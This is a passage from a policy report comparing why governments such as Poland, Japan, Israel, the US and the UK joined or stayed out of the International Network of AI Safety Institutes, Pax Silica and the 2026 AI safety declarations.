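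Free-riding has worked well for India, which got test results in Telugu and Hindi without joining because members' own institutions had people who spoke those languages. But India had no say in which languages were tested. Nobody tested Polish, Portuguese or Arabic in the second or third exercise, and a government that wants its language covered cannot rely on a member happening to employ people who speak it.

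Using the published results without joining also takes some technical skill. A ministry that read only South Korea's figures on data leaks would have a much worse opinion of the same models than one that read only Singapore's. Its officials would need to know how the two institutes built their tests to understand why. A government with no evaluators may not be able to judge the report, and taking part is one way to learn. Reading is nearly as good as joining for a government that wants general guidance, but joining is probably worth the staff time for one that is trying to build an institute.

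Members have access to more than the published reports. They can help choose the tasks, compare code and logs before publication, and discuss disagreements with the people who ran the tests. The reports also do not identify which model got which score, so a reader learns that one agent was twice as likely to pass as another but cannot tell which one to avoid. The institutes that ran the tests must have known.

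Yet membership does not seem to give countries access to the most sensitive information. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. One of its stated tasks is to inform "allied governments" about new capabilities and risks, and some of Britain's allies are outside the Network. A close ally that is not a member may therefore learn more about an unreleased model than a member such as Kenya does.

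## Poland and representation through the European Union

An EU country can take part in the Network without sending anyone to its meetings, because the European Commission's AI Office is a member on behalf of the whole Union. Of the 27 member states, only France also has its own seat. Poland is a good test of whether this arrangement explains why other EU governments do less themselves. It has a public research centre for AI security and a new AI regulator, and it signed the 2025 Paris statement, but its name was missing from both the Call for Control and the Paris Call.

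### One seat for 27 governments

The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, so its staff answer to the Commission and not to national governments. Its place in the Network matches its legal powers. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a study of the Polish case by the think tank interface, says that under the EU's AI Act only the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which include frontier models. National authorities oversee particular AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications. A Polish regulator worried about a new OpenAI model would have to take the matter to the AI Office.

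Poland can put its views forward mainly through the European AI Board, where each member state has one representative. The Board advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities, and its subgroups let officials exchange information. In March 2025 its agenda included national enforcement and the Commission's forthcoming codes of practice. The AI Act also allows the Board to advise the Commission on international matters, so Poland's representative could ask the AI Office to raise an issue in the Network. But the other 26 member states could make requests too, and the Commission would not have to follow Poland's.

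None of the Network's language tests covered Polish, although Poland has built a national language model, PLLuM, and so presumably has people who could have done the work. This suggests that a country without its own seat can miss out on tests in its language. The AI Office can pass on what it learns from such tests, but Polish engineers do not get practice in running them.

EU representation does have one advantage over an ordinary seat, because the AI Office is also a regulator. CSIS noted in 2024 that the office might draw on the Network's work when writing codes of practice for frontier developers, so the Network's methods could affect what companies must do in Poland. India can read the same guidance but has no regulator in the Network.

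Member states can have more influence when the EU is deciding whether to sign an agreement. The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026, according to a Commission spokesperson quoted in *Евросоюз присоединился к проекту Pax Silica, заявили в Еврокомиссии* (2026), by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. When the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact that November, EU governments objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump chce rozszerzyć sojusz AI, UE oponuje* (2026). It is not clear whether Poland objected.

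### A research centre and a regulator

In December 2024, a month after the Network first met, the Polish research institute NASK turned its AI division into an AI Security Research Centre. According to the OECD's entry on the *Artificial Intelligence Security Research Centre at the Research and Academic Computer Network* (2025), the centre focuses on cybersecurity and the safe use of AI, including weaknesses in AI systems and malicious uses of them. It is also tasked with helping to shape international approaches to AI safety. This work resembles part of what the Network's members do, although the centre's stated tasks do not include testing frontier models before release. Since the Network accepts government-mandated offices as well as institutes, the centre could plausibly represent Poland.

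Poland's other new body is the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI). A law of 3 July 2026 created it, and on 18 September the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, chose Pamela Krzypkowska as its first chair by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). Krzypkowska is a former digital ministry official who had been responsible for PLLuM. KRiBSI also has two deputy chairs and four members nominated by the regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecommunications. In Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026), deputy digital minister Dariusz Standerski said he expected the commission to begin work in November.

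KRiBSI is a regulator, not an AI safety institute, despite the word "safety" in its name. It enforces the AI Act in Poland and serves as the main contact point for EU institutions. Krzypkowska planned to begin by inspecting apps that "undress" people in photographs and systems that assess employees' emotions. She also wanted to check whether platforms label deepfakes. A national regulator can act on these problems, but the law leaves frontier models to the AI Office. A government that has to pay for KRiBSI anyway may see a second body to test those models as duplication.

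Funding was already a problem. In September 2025 the digital ministry proposed an independent agency with 100 staff by 2027 and a budget of 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years. It argued that several regulators would end up competing for Poland's few AI specialists. The finance ministry objected that the AI Act did not require a new agency. It first suggested a unit inside the digital ministry, and later one inside the telecommunications regulator. Under the compromise of February 2026, KRiBSI kept its powers but would rely on digital ministry staff instead of having its own office, which cut the projected cost to about 278 million złoty.

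This dispute was about enforcing EU law, which is mandatory for Poland. Joining the Network is optional, so the digital ministry would probably find it even harder to get money for it. The ministry would also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists. Still, the Network has no known fee, and Kenya took part with few resources, so cost alone is a weak explanation for Poland's absence.

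### More time for the rules, more money for computing

Poland has wanted lighter digital rules and more time to apply them. Simplifying those rules was one of the priorities of its EU presidency in the first half of 2025. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026. They would start once technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Standerski has argued that businesses cannot be expected to adapt fully to complicated duties when the Commission has not yet issued guidance. According to naTemat's *Nie 50 nowych artykułów, a 50 mld euro*, Poland was building coalitions in September 2026 to stop what it saw as overregulation.

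Poland also had a practical reason to want a delay. By early 2026 only nine member states had officially designated their national authorities, and Poland was not one of them.

This does not mean that Poland opposes testing frontier models. The delay concerned high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models are separate. But a government trying to reduce regulation at home may be slow to sign a text in favor of mandatory testing.

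Poland has been more willing to spend on computing. In July 2026 the government committed 400 million złoty (about €93 million) to a bid for an AI gigafactory, a large computing centre under an EU programme. According to PAP's *Poland signs AI gigafactory agreement under EU program, official says*, the centre would start with 25,000 AI accelerators, specialised chips that train and run models, and could grow to at least 75,000. A private consortium would run the centre. Poland and the EU would each buy 17 percent of the centre's capacity, and the consortium would sell the rest. Poland still has to win the competition to host one of four medium-sized sites. If it does, the centre should open in early 2028.

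Poland would buy its share over five years. If it spread the 400 million złoty evenly, it would spend about 80 million a year on computing, nearly three times the average annual cost projected for KRiBSI. Some of this computing power could run safety tests, though the government presents the project as a way to strengthen European technology.

### Missing from both declarations

Poland was not on the launch list of the Call for Control. It was also missing from the first list of Paris Call signatories, six governments named in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and from the later Dutch list of nine. Both calls remained open for endorsement, and it is unclear whether Poland has since signed either. Polish officials do not appear to have explained the country's absence or said whether they were invited.

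Prime Minister Donald Tusk's remarks on AI in November come closest to an explanation. On 13 November, four days after the Paris meeting, Tusk urged EU countries to pool their AI funding, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Tusk issues statement proposing unification of Europe on AI race* (2026) and Money.pl's *Tak Tusk chce zrewolucjonizować AI. "Zacznijmy działać* (2026). Six days later he announced that Warsaw would host a European AI summit in early 2027. He said it would aim for joint action towards technological sovereignty rather than "another set of declarations", according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tusk chce zorganizować europejski szczyt AI w Polsce. Wskazał kluczowe cele* (2026).

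Tusk proposed two projects for the summit: a research centre modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which would develop European models, and a consortium modelled on Airbus, which would develop AI for industry and robotics. He also said that Europe should move away from a "purely defensive" approach to regulation. He was responding to an open letter from 59 scientists, experts and business leaders, and did not mention the Call for Control or the Paris Call. His remark about declarations fits Poland's absence from both, but it is not evidence that he had refused to sign them.

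Krzypkowska has been more sceptical about the risks themselves. Nine days after the Call for Control launched, in Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), she dismissed talk of AI agents taking control as anthropomorphism, because people design and train these systems and should answer for them. She also warned that fear attracts attention and can be profitable, and wanted to focus on present harms, such as an algorithm wrongly deciding who gets a job. But she runs a regulator and does not decide which declarations Poland signs. The Paris Call also has a section on developers' responsibility, which is close to her argument.

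Poland does take part in some international meetings on AI. In February 2026 it sent a deputy digital minister, Rafał Rosiński, to the AI Impact Summit in India, according to gov.pl's *Undersecretary of State at the Ministry of Digitalization Rafał Rosiński Participates* (2026). He met Indian ministers and officials, and his delegation joined EU-India business round tables. The visit seems to have been at least as much about trade as about safety.

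### Threats closer to home

On 13 February 2026 Poland became an associate member of the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, which the G7 set up in 2018 to counter foreign threats to democracies. The Polish government said membership would improve information sharing and help it respond faster to hybrid threats and disinformation campaigns (gov.pl's *Poland Joins the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism* (2026)). It also said Poland could contribute its own expertise on foreign interference, including in cyberspace.

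The mechanism shows that Poland will join a specialised international group when it sees a clear benefit, although the mechanism is not an AI body. Poland made two other security decisions in the same autumn as the declarations. On 18 September, three days before the launch of the Call for Control, it joined Ukraine and nine other European countries in a coalition to defend against ballistic missiles (Xinhua's *Poland joins European anti-ballistic missile coalition* (2026)). In October it signed a declaration on closer security ties with Norway, which had just launched the Call with Finland (Notes From Poland's *Poland and Norway sign declaration on deepening security ties* (2026)).

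Poland's technical work on AI has a similar emphasis. NASK's centre focuses on cybersecurity. On 3 December the digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, signed a recommendation that begins the country's switch to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Money.pl's *Gawkowski reaguje na ruch amerykańskich gigantów. "Pilne działania analityczne"* (2026) presented this as a response to moves by large American companies.

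Poland seems to put its effort where it sees a nearby threat, above all from Russia. Polish officials gave hybrid threats as their reason for joining the G7 mechanism, but they have not said that such threats made them neglect frontier AI. This inference also explains what Poland joined better than what it did not sign. Norway, Finland, Estonia and Latvia also border Russia, and all four backed the Call for Control. The Netherlands belongs to both the G7 mechanism and the missile coalition, and it signed both AI declarations. Signing takes little effort, so a government can do it while spending most of its time on other threats.

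### Why other EU governments did more

The table compares Poland with six other EU countries. The EU itself signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, and the Commission's president backed the Call for Control.

| Country | Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | Own seat in the Network | Call for Control, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | signed | yes | absent | signed |
| Germany | signed | no | signed | absent |
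| Italy | signed | no | absent | absent |
| Finland | EU only | no | signed | signed |
| Netherlands | EU only | no | signed | signed |
| Estonia | EU only | no | signed | absent |
| Poland | EU only | no | absent | absent |

Germany and Italy went further than Poland in 2024 but, like Poland, got no seat of their own in the Network. Their lack of an institute is not a convincing reason, because France got a seat without one. According to CSIS, France had only a new evaluation programme run by two research bodies at the time. The organisers may have thought that the AI Office and France were enough for one bloc, but they did not say so.

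Germany and Italy have since diverged. Germany intends its new institute to join the Network, so it evidently does not consider the AI Office's seat sufficient. Italy, like Poland, was absent from both declarations at their launch, so its signature in Seoul was a poor predictor of what it would do two years later.

Finland, Estonia and the Netherlands have no greater role in the Network than Poland, yet they signed more. EU representation therefore doesn't prevent a government from acting in its own name. It may make not signing easier, since a government can point to the Commission's signature, but Poland does not appear to have used that argument.

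Regional ties probably matter more. Six EU countries belong to the Nordic-Baltic group, and four of them (Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Latvia) backed the Call at its launch. Of the other 21 EU countries, only Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain did. Norway and Finland may have approached their closest partners first, or those partners may have been easier to persuade. Either way, Poland's absence was typical of EU countries outside the region and may not need an explanation specific to Poland.

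The Nordic-Baltic countries also show that a government can pursue both sovereignty and safety. Norway is preparing to follow up on the Call in 2027, and the region's ministers have adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty that warns against relying on too few providers, according to Nordic Defence Sector. Tusk's wish for European technology therefore does not in itself prevent Poland from signing either declaration.

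Germany is trying to join the Network. If the members admit it as a second EU country, Poland could reasonably ask whether NASK's centre would qualify. If they turn Germany down because the AI Office already represents it, Poland will have little reason to apply.

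## Alliance with the United States: Japan and Israel

Poland relies on the United States for much of its defence and, like the United States, signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call. Governments may decide which AI bodies to join partly by following the country that protects them. Japan and Israel are good tests of this idea because both depend on American military support and technology, and both have strong AI research. Yet Japan helped found the Network, and Israel is not a member.

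### What the claim predicts

The claim combines two motives. A government that relies on American protection may want to join initiatives that Washington leads and avoid those it dislikes. It may also need American technology. American companies design most of the advanced chips used for AI and develop most of the leading models, and the US government controls exports of the chips.

If the claim is right, allies should join American-led bodies, stay out of those that the United States rejects, and change their positions when it does. Their officials should also mention the alliance, or access to chips and models, when explaining their decisions. Evidence against the claim would include allies often signing texts that the United States did not sign, or close allies missing from American-led bodies that other states have joined. An ally's signature on an American text is weaker evidence for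 the claim than it seems, because the ally may have wanted the same thing anyway.

The founding of the Network partly fits the idea that US allies are more likely to join. All of America's partners in the Seoul Statement of Intent had defence treaties with it, except Singapore and the EU itself. Kenya's late addition fits too. In June 2024 President Biden made Kenya a major non-NATO ally, a legal status that brings military and economic privileges but no promise of defence. Three months later the United States named Kenya as a member of the Network. But Israel, Qatar and Bahrain had held the same status for years, and none of them became a member.

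### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. The coalition aims to make members less dependent on China for the minerals, chips, energy and manufacturing needed for AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, designed it.

Accounts of the first signatories differ. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, lists seven: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* leaves out Israel, reporting that it attended without signing, as did the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists Israel among the existing signatories when Qatar joined on 12 January 2026, so Israel had signed by then. The United Arab Emirates joined the same month.

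At a summit in Washington on 25 June, Helberg announced nine new parties to Pax Silica, including the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. This brought the total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Helberg gave the total as 24 a day later, in IANS's *AI security* (2026), and Kertai counted 25 by August.

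By then 35 countries had also signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg told IANS that people should appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology". A government can agree with him and still want someone to test frontier models, but his view is very different from the Call for Control.

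CEPA, a Washington think tank, found the criteria for joining Pax Silica unclear, but observed that most of the founders control something the AI supply chain needs. Japan has specialist chemicals and optics, for example, and Australia has critical minerals. Washington may have chosen members mainly for their industries and only secondarily as allies, which is a serious alternative to the alliance explanation. Poland, a close ally with no comparable control over the supply chain, does not appear to have joined in its own name. But industrial importance doesn't fully explain membership either, since Taiwan and the Netherlands are both vital to chipmaking and both began as guests.

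So far, members have received more promises than money. In March 2026, the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much had been spent. The department also promised up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The project's public listing showed total funding of $0, and Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed any award by 17 November. Governments may be joining in the hope of later benefits, but few can have joined because of what earlier members had gained.

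### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a retreat Helberg convened for Pax Silica's founders. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two kinds of assets that the signatories want to protect. The first is sensitive technology, including software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge, where theft or a hostile takeover could give a rival a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The second is infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories also proposed five working groups:

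- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important sectors of the economy
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

None of these groups has the job of testing models for safety. Pax Silica's declaration uses "security" to mean keeping technology out of hostile hands and keeping supplies moving. A company could buy every chip from a trusted supplier, guard its models perfectly, and still release one that helps people make weapons. The Network's members work on that risk, which Pax Silica does not address.

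The signatories took on no treaty obligations, and the text creates no automatic tariffs or trade bans, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The text does not name China, but Chinese officials apparently had little doubt that it was the target. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the government newspaper Science and Technology Daily accuses the ten signatories of building an "exclusive small circle".

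Six of the ten belong to the Network. The Network's other members, Canada, France, Kenya and the EU, did not sign. No EU country signed, although several belong to Pax Silica. Some may not have been invited, since the retreat was for founders, but EU governments were also objecting that month to American plans for a broader pact.

### Chips, models and "trusted partners"

The US government has sorted countries by trust before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 partners, including Japan, buy advanced American chips with few limits. The rule would have capped purchases by a much larger group that included Israel, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

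Of the eight countries in the Network besides the United States, all but Kenya and Singapore were in the rule's top group. The Network came first, so those six did not join to get a good place under the rule. The same administration probably trusted the same countries both times. Israel, an American ally with close military support, still faced limits on chips under the rule.

At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American AI models, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. The week before, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which cut off every foreign user. At the summit, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set international rules for AI, and Canada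 agreed.

This is probably the best evidence for the technology half of the claim. Allied governments had just seen that Washington could cut off their access to a model overnight, so they had good reason to want trusted-partner status. However, the G7 does not appear to have published a test for that status, and there is no sign that joining the Network or Pax Silica would be enough to qualify. The shutdown could also push governments away from seeking that status, because any country can download the leading Chinese open models and run them without continued permission from Washington or Beijing.

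### Japan's own reasons for joining

Japan's interest in rules for advanced AI began before the Network existed. It chaired the G7 in 2023, and the group's leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit that May. By the end of October they had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing the most advanced systems. The code covers looking for risks before and after release, testing systems, publishing their capabilities and limits, and sharing information about incidents. In 2024 Japan brought in governments outside the G7 through the friends group, and in 2025 the OECD began publishing companies' own reports on how they follow the code.

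Japan opened its AI safety institute in February 2024, three months after Britain, inside a public agency that promotes information technology. Even without American pressure, Japan had reasons to act then. It had just persuaded the G7 to ask companies for testing, but had no specialist body to advise companies on how to test. Britain and the United States had already announced institutes, so a Japanese one would have partners from the start. This explanation is an inference from the order of events, and Japan may also have wanted to keep up with Washington.

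Japan regulates AI lightly at home. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, and it expects them to cooperate. This approach is common among countries without a frontier developer. Across the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and where governments dealt with models directly, they mostly built the ability to observe them. An institute that tests and advises suits such a policy well because it gives the government some knowledge of what models can do without a licensing system that Japanese industry might resent.

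Japan's stated gains are influence over the rules and wider use of AI. The 2025 Act treats AI as important to the economy and to national security, and one of its basic principles is that Japan should take a leading role in international cooperation. In the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, Japan's institute and the other members hope to support "interoperable principles and best practices", which would help Japanese companies that sell in several markets. In the Paris Call, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories want to "lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". None of these texts mentions the American alliance, though a government would be unlikely to give that as its reason in public.

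Japan signed the Paris Call and then, within a week, the San Francisco Declaration. Britain is the only other government that signed both. The two texts do not conflict. One deals with the safety of models, the other protects a supply chain in which Japan has valuable industries, and neither is legally binding.

Like Japan, South Korea relies on American troops, has an important chip industry, belongs to the Network, and signed in San Francisco. But it signed neither the Paris Call nor the Call for Control. The American alliance cannot explain why the two countries acted differently, because both have it. Japan's G7 ties with France, which organised the Paris Call, are one possible reason, but I have seen no statement from either government that settles the question.

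### Israel signs a treaty and joins a coalition

Israel does make international commitments on AI. On 5 September 2024, Israel, the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU.

The convention goes further than the summit declarations because it legally binds states that ratify it. They must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to reduce them. But the convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Wrobel points out in *Israel signs global treaty to address risks of artificial intelligence* that the treaty also sets no fines or other sanctions.

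Wrobel says that 57 countries signed the convention, but that is the number that negotiated it (the 46 members and eleven others). The five Latin American negotiators had still not signed by July 2025. Schwab and colleagues note that no country from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia took part in the negotiations. Israel and Japan both did, unlike most countries, and Japan signed the convention in February 2025.

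The reasons Israeli officials gave partly support the alliance claim. Gila Gamliel, then minister of innovation, said signing made Israel a full partner in shaping international policy. Gilad Noam, a deputy attorney general, said that Israel had to stay involved in international processes despite the war, and that it wanted to signal shared aims to its allies and friends.

Officials explained Pax Silica similarly but put more emphasis on industry. Avi Simhon, who chairs the National Economic Council, told The Jerusalem Post that taking part was "a badge of honor" for Israel and its technology companies. After the signing in San Francisco, Erez Askal, head of the National AI Directorate in the prime minister's office, said real technological sovereignty came from deep alliances rather than isolation. He also expected Israel to contribute its experience in defence and cybersecurity, according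 to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026).

### Why Israel is outside the Network

Israel does not appear to have an AI safety institute or to have announced plans for one. The body with the most similar name, the National Institute for Impact-Driven Artificial Intelligence, promotes the practical use of AI to help the economy grow. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets five objectives: better research infrastructure, more AI in high-tech industry, more AI in government, a stronger international position, and preparation of the wider economy. It includes some work on safe AI in the public sector, but none of the five objectives is to set up a body to test frontier models.

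It is also unclear whether Israel ever asked to join the Network or whether the members offered it a place. Officials do not seem to have explained Israel's absence. There are several possible reasons, some better supported than others.

The alliance claim does not fit Israel's case. The United States led the Network at its founding, and Israel is one of America's closest partners. If security ties decided membership, Israel should have been an early candidate.

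Industrial policy is the best-documented explanation for Israel's absence from the Network. By April 2025 Israel had budgeted about 1 billion shekels for its AI programme, and the government listed shortages of researchers and computing power among its main problems. Israel ranked in the world's top ten for private AI investment and wanted to stay there. A government with those priorities may well put its scarce experts into research and industry. But this better explains why Israel has no AI safety institute than why it is not a member of the Network, which did not require members to have one. Japan wants growth too, yet it has an institute. Israel is also building language tools for Hebrew and Arabic, which the Network's second and third exercises did not cover, so it had something specific to offer.

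The idea that diplomatic isolation kept Israel out of the Network is conjecture. The Network began work in November 2024, during the war in Gaza, and some members may have preferred not to work with Israel in public. Yet Israel had signed the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit six months earlier and the Council of Europe's convention that September. It later joined Pax Silica, a coalition that includes Britain, Japan, Australia and also Qatar, with which Israel has a hostile relationship. Isolation might affect one group and not another, but nobody has produced evidence that it affected the Network.

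The idea that Israel holds back to protect security secrets is also conjecture, though it has a more plausible basis. The defence ministry's research directorate helps to run the national programme, which leaves defence uses of AI to other bodies. Askal is a reserve brigadier general. Israeli officials could reasonably worry that joint work on cyberattacks would reveal what their own experts can do. But members of the Network choose what to share, and AISI takes part while working closely with British security agencies. The programme also calls for Israel to join international forums on AI standards to keep its "freedom of action", which gives officials who share that aim a reason to take part when others write the rules.

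Israel's absence from the Network may not reflect any Israeli decision. The best explanation may be that Israel was not in the founding group and the Network has not admitted anyone since. The founders started with the G7, the EU and three partners in Asia and the Pacific, and added Kenya.

### States that work with both sides

The United Arab Emirates has no defence treaty with the United States and belongs to BRICS alongside China and Russia, but it has moved close to Washington on AI. It joined Pax Silica in January 2026, held a three-way economic dialogue with the United States and Israel in June, and signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as stopping unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

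Access to American technology is a likely motive for the United Arab Emirates, which wants to be a centre for AI and needs chips that the US government licenses for export. Helberg has cited the Emirati and Israeli technology sectors as proof that partners benefit from American technology. But the United Arab Emirates also backed the Call for Control, which the United States did not. Either the US government did not object, or the Emirati government did not think an objection would do it much harm.

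Kazakhstan's example suggests that governments do not always have to choose between the United States and China. In late June 2026 Helberg announced that Kazakhstan would sign up to Pax Silica and that it and the United States planned an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies. About three weeks later Kazakhstan became a founder of the China-led WAICO, and in September it backed the Call for Control. The Next Web described the American and Chinese approaches that summer as a structural split, but Kazakhstan was still able to join both sides, probably because neither asked for much in return.

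### Allies that signed without Washington

The table shows what America's nine partners in the San Francisco Declaration did elsewhere. The United States signed neither of the two declarations in the last columns.

| Country | Member of the Network | Call for Control, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | yes | signed | absent |
| India | no | absent | absent |
| Israel | no | absent | absent |
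| Japan | yes | absent | signed |
| Qatar | no | absent | absent |
| Singapore | yes | signed | absent |
| South Korea | yes | absent | absent |
| United Arab Emirates | no | signed | absent |
| United Kingdom | yes | absent | signed |

Five of the nine partners signed one of the two declarations. Worldwide, only 24 governments signed either, about one in eight UN members. The partners were therefore much more likely than other governments to sign a declaration that the United States did not, which is the opposite of what the strict version of the claim predicts. Organisers probably approached countries with strong AI sectors first, which would explain some of the difference.

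The full list of 24 supports the same conclusion. Fifteen of them have defence treaties with the United States, mostly through NATO. Finland and Norway, which launched the Call for Control, also belong to Pax Silica. Canada signed both declarations in the same year it supported an American-led coalition on AI at the G7.

These signatures were not necessarily acts of defiance. Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, and there is no public evidence that American officials asked allies to stay away from either text. An ally could sign knowing that Washington would not mind. A much better test would be a declaration that the United States openly told its allies to reject. The closest case so far is November's dispute over widening Pax Silica, in which the objectors were EU governments that depend on NATO.

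## Domestic politics in the United States and Britain

The United States has changed its position on AI agreements more abruptly than most of its allies. Its institute chaired the Network's first meeting on 21 November 2024. On 11 February 2025, after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, the American government refused to sign the Paris statement. American companies and experts had much the same abilities on both dates, and China was the main rival throughout, so neither capacity nor rivalry easily explains the change.

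A new government can change course this fast because little of the cooperation is set in law. It can refuse to sign a declaration without legislative approval, and a minister can rename an institute that belongs to a department. Britain refused to sign the same declaration and renamed its own institute in the same week. By the end of 2026, however, Britain was coordinating the Network and asking for a global agreement on AI, while the United States still rejected global governance.

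### How the American position hardened

In Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped to found GPAI in 2020, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Biden's government then signed the Bletchley Declaration, led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's convention. The policy of 2025 therefore broke with Trump's own record as well as Biden's, so a change of party cannot fully explain it. By then, AI had also become far more important to the American economy and to competition with China than it had been in 2020.

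The American government gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris declaration, according to Law Gazette. The best evidence of its motives is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and wanted pro-growth policies to come before safety, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying those states would use it to take over their partners' information infrastructure, as DW reported. American officials had not yet rejected global governance as such.

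The head of the American institute stepped down early in 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, removing "safety" from its name. Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety", but CAISI would still test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess rivals' models and represent American interests abroad, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

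In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration objected that many international bodies favoured "burdensome regulations", promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, and were falling under Chinese influence. It proposed instead to export American technology so that American standards would spread with it.

The objection became general two months later, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He called worries about "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation and a danger to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. CSIS found that the United States was alone in pushing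 back against multilateral governance. Yet the day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI-enabled verification system, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. His administration evidently saw some use in international checks if it designed them itself.

American officials have held this position since. Kratsios told the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Pax Silica summit in June, Jacob Helberg instead proposed "innovation sovereignty" to other governments. He meant that a country should aim to contribute to future breakthroughs with other free-market economies, rather than try to build every layer of the technology itself (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

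### Voluntary controls at home

The administration does want to know what the most capable models can do. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets developers volunteer to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead and leaves NIST, CAISI's parent, with a consultative role. It was unclear whether this access would be connected to CAISI's own testing agreements with developers. CAISI, the US member of the Network, could therefore end up with a smaller role in the government's work on frontier models than other agencies.

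Public opinion has affected domestic policy more than foreign policy. Communities across the United States, with support from both parties, have opposed new data centres. On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House for a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI. The executives signed a voluntary accord and agreed to give more money to schools near data centres or take steps to cut energy costs, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

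Under the accord, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. The signatories said it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society objected that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

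At a meeting on 3 December, companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Voter pressure had thus produced some dated commitments, which the Paris Call lacks. But that pressure did not persuade the government to sign the Paris Call, which came six weeks after the accord.

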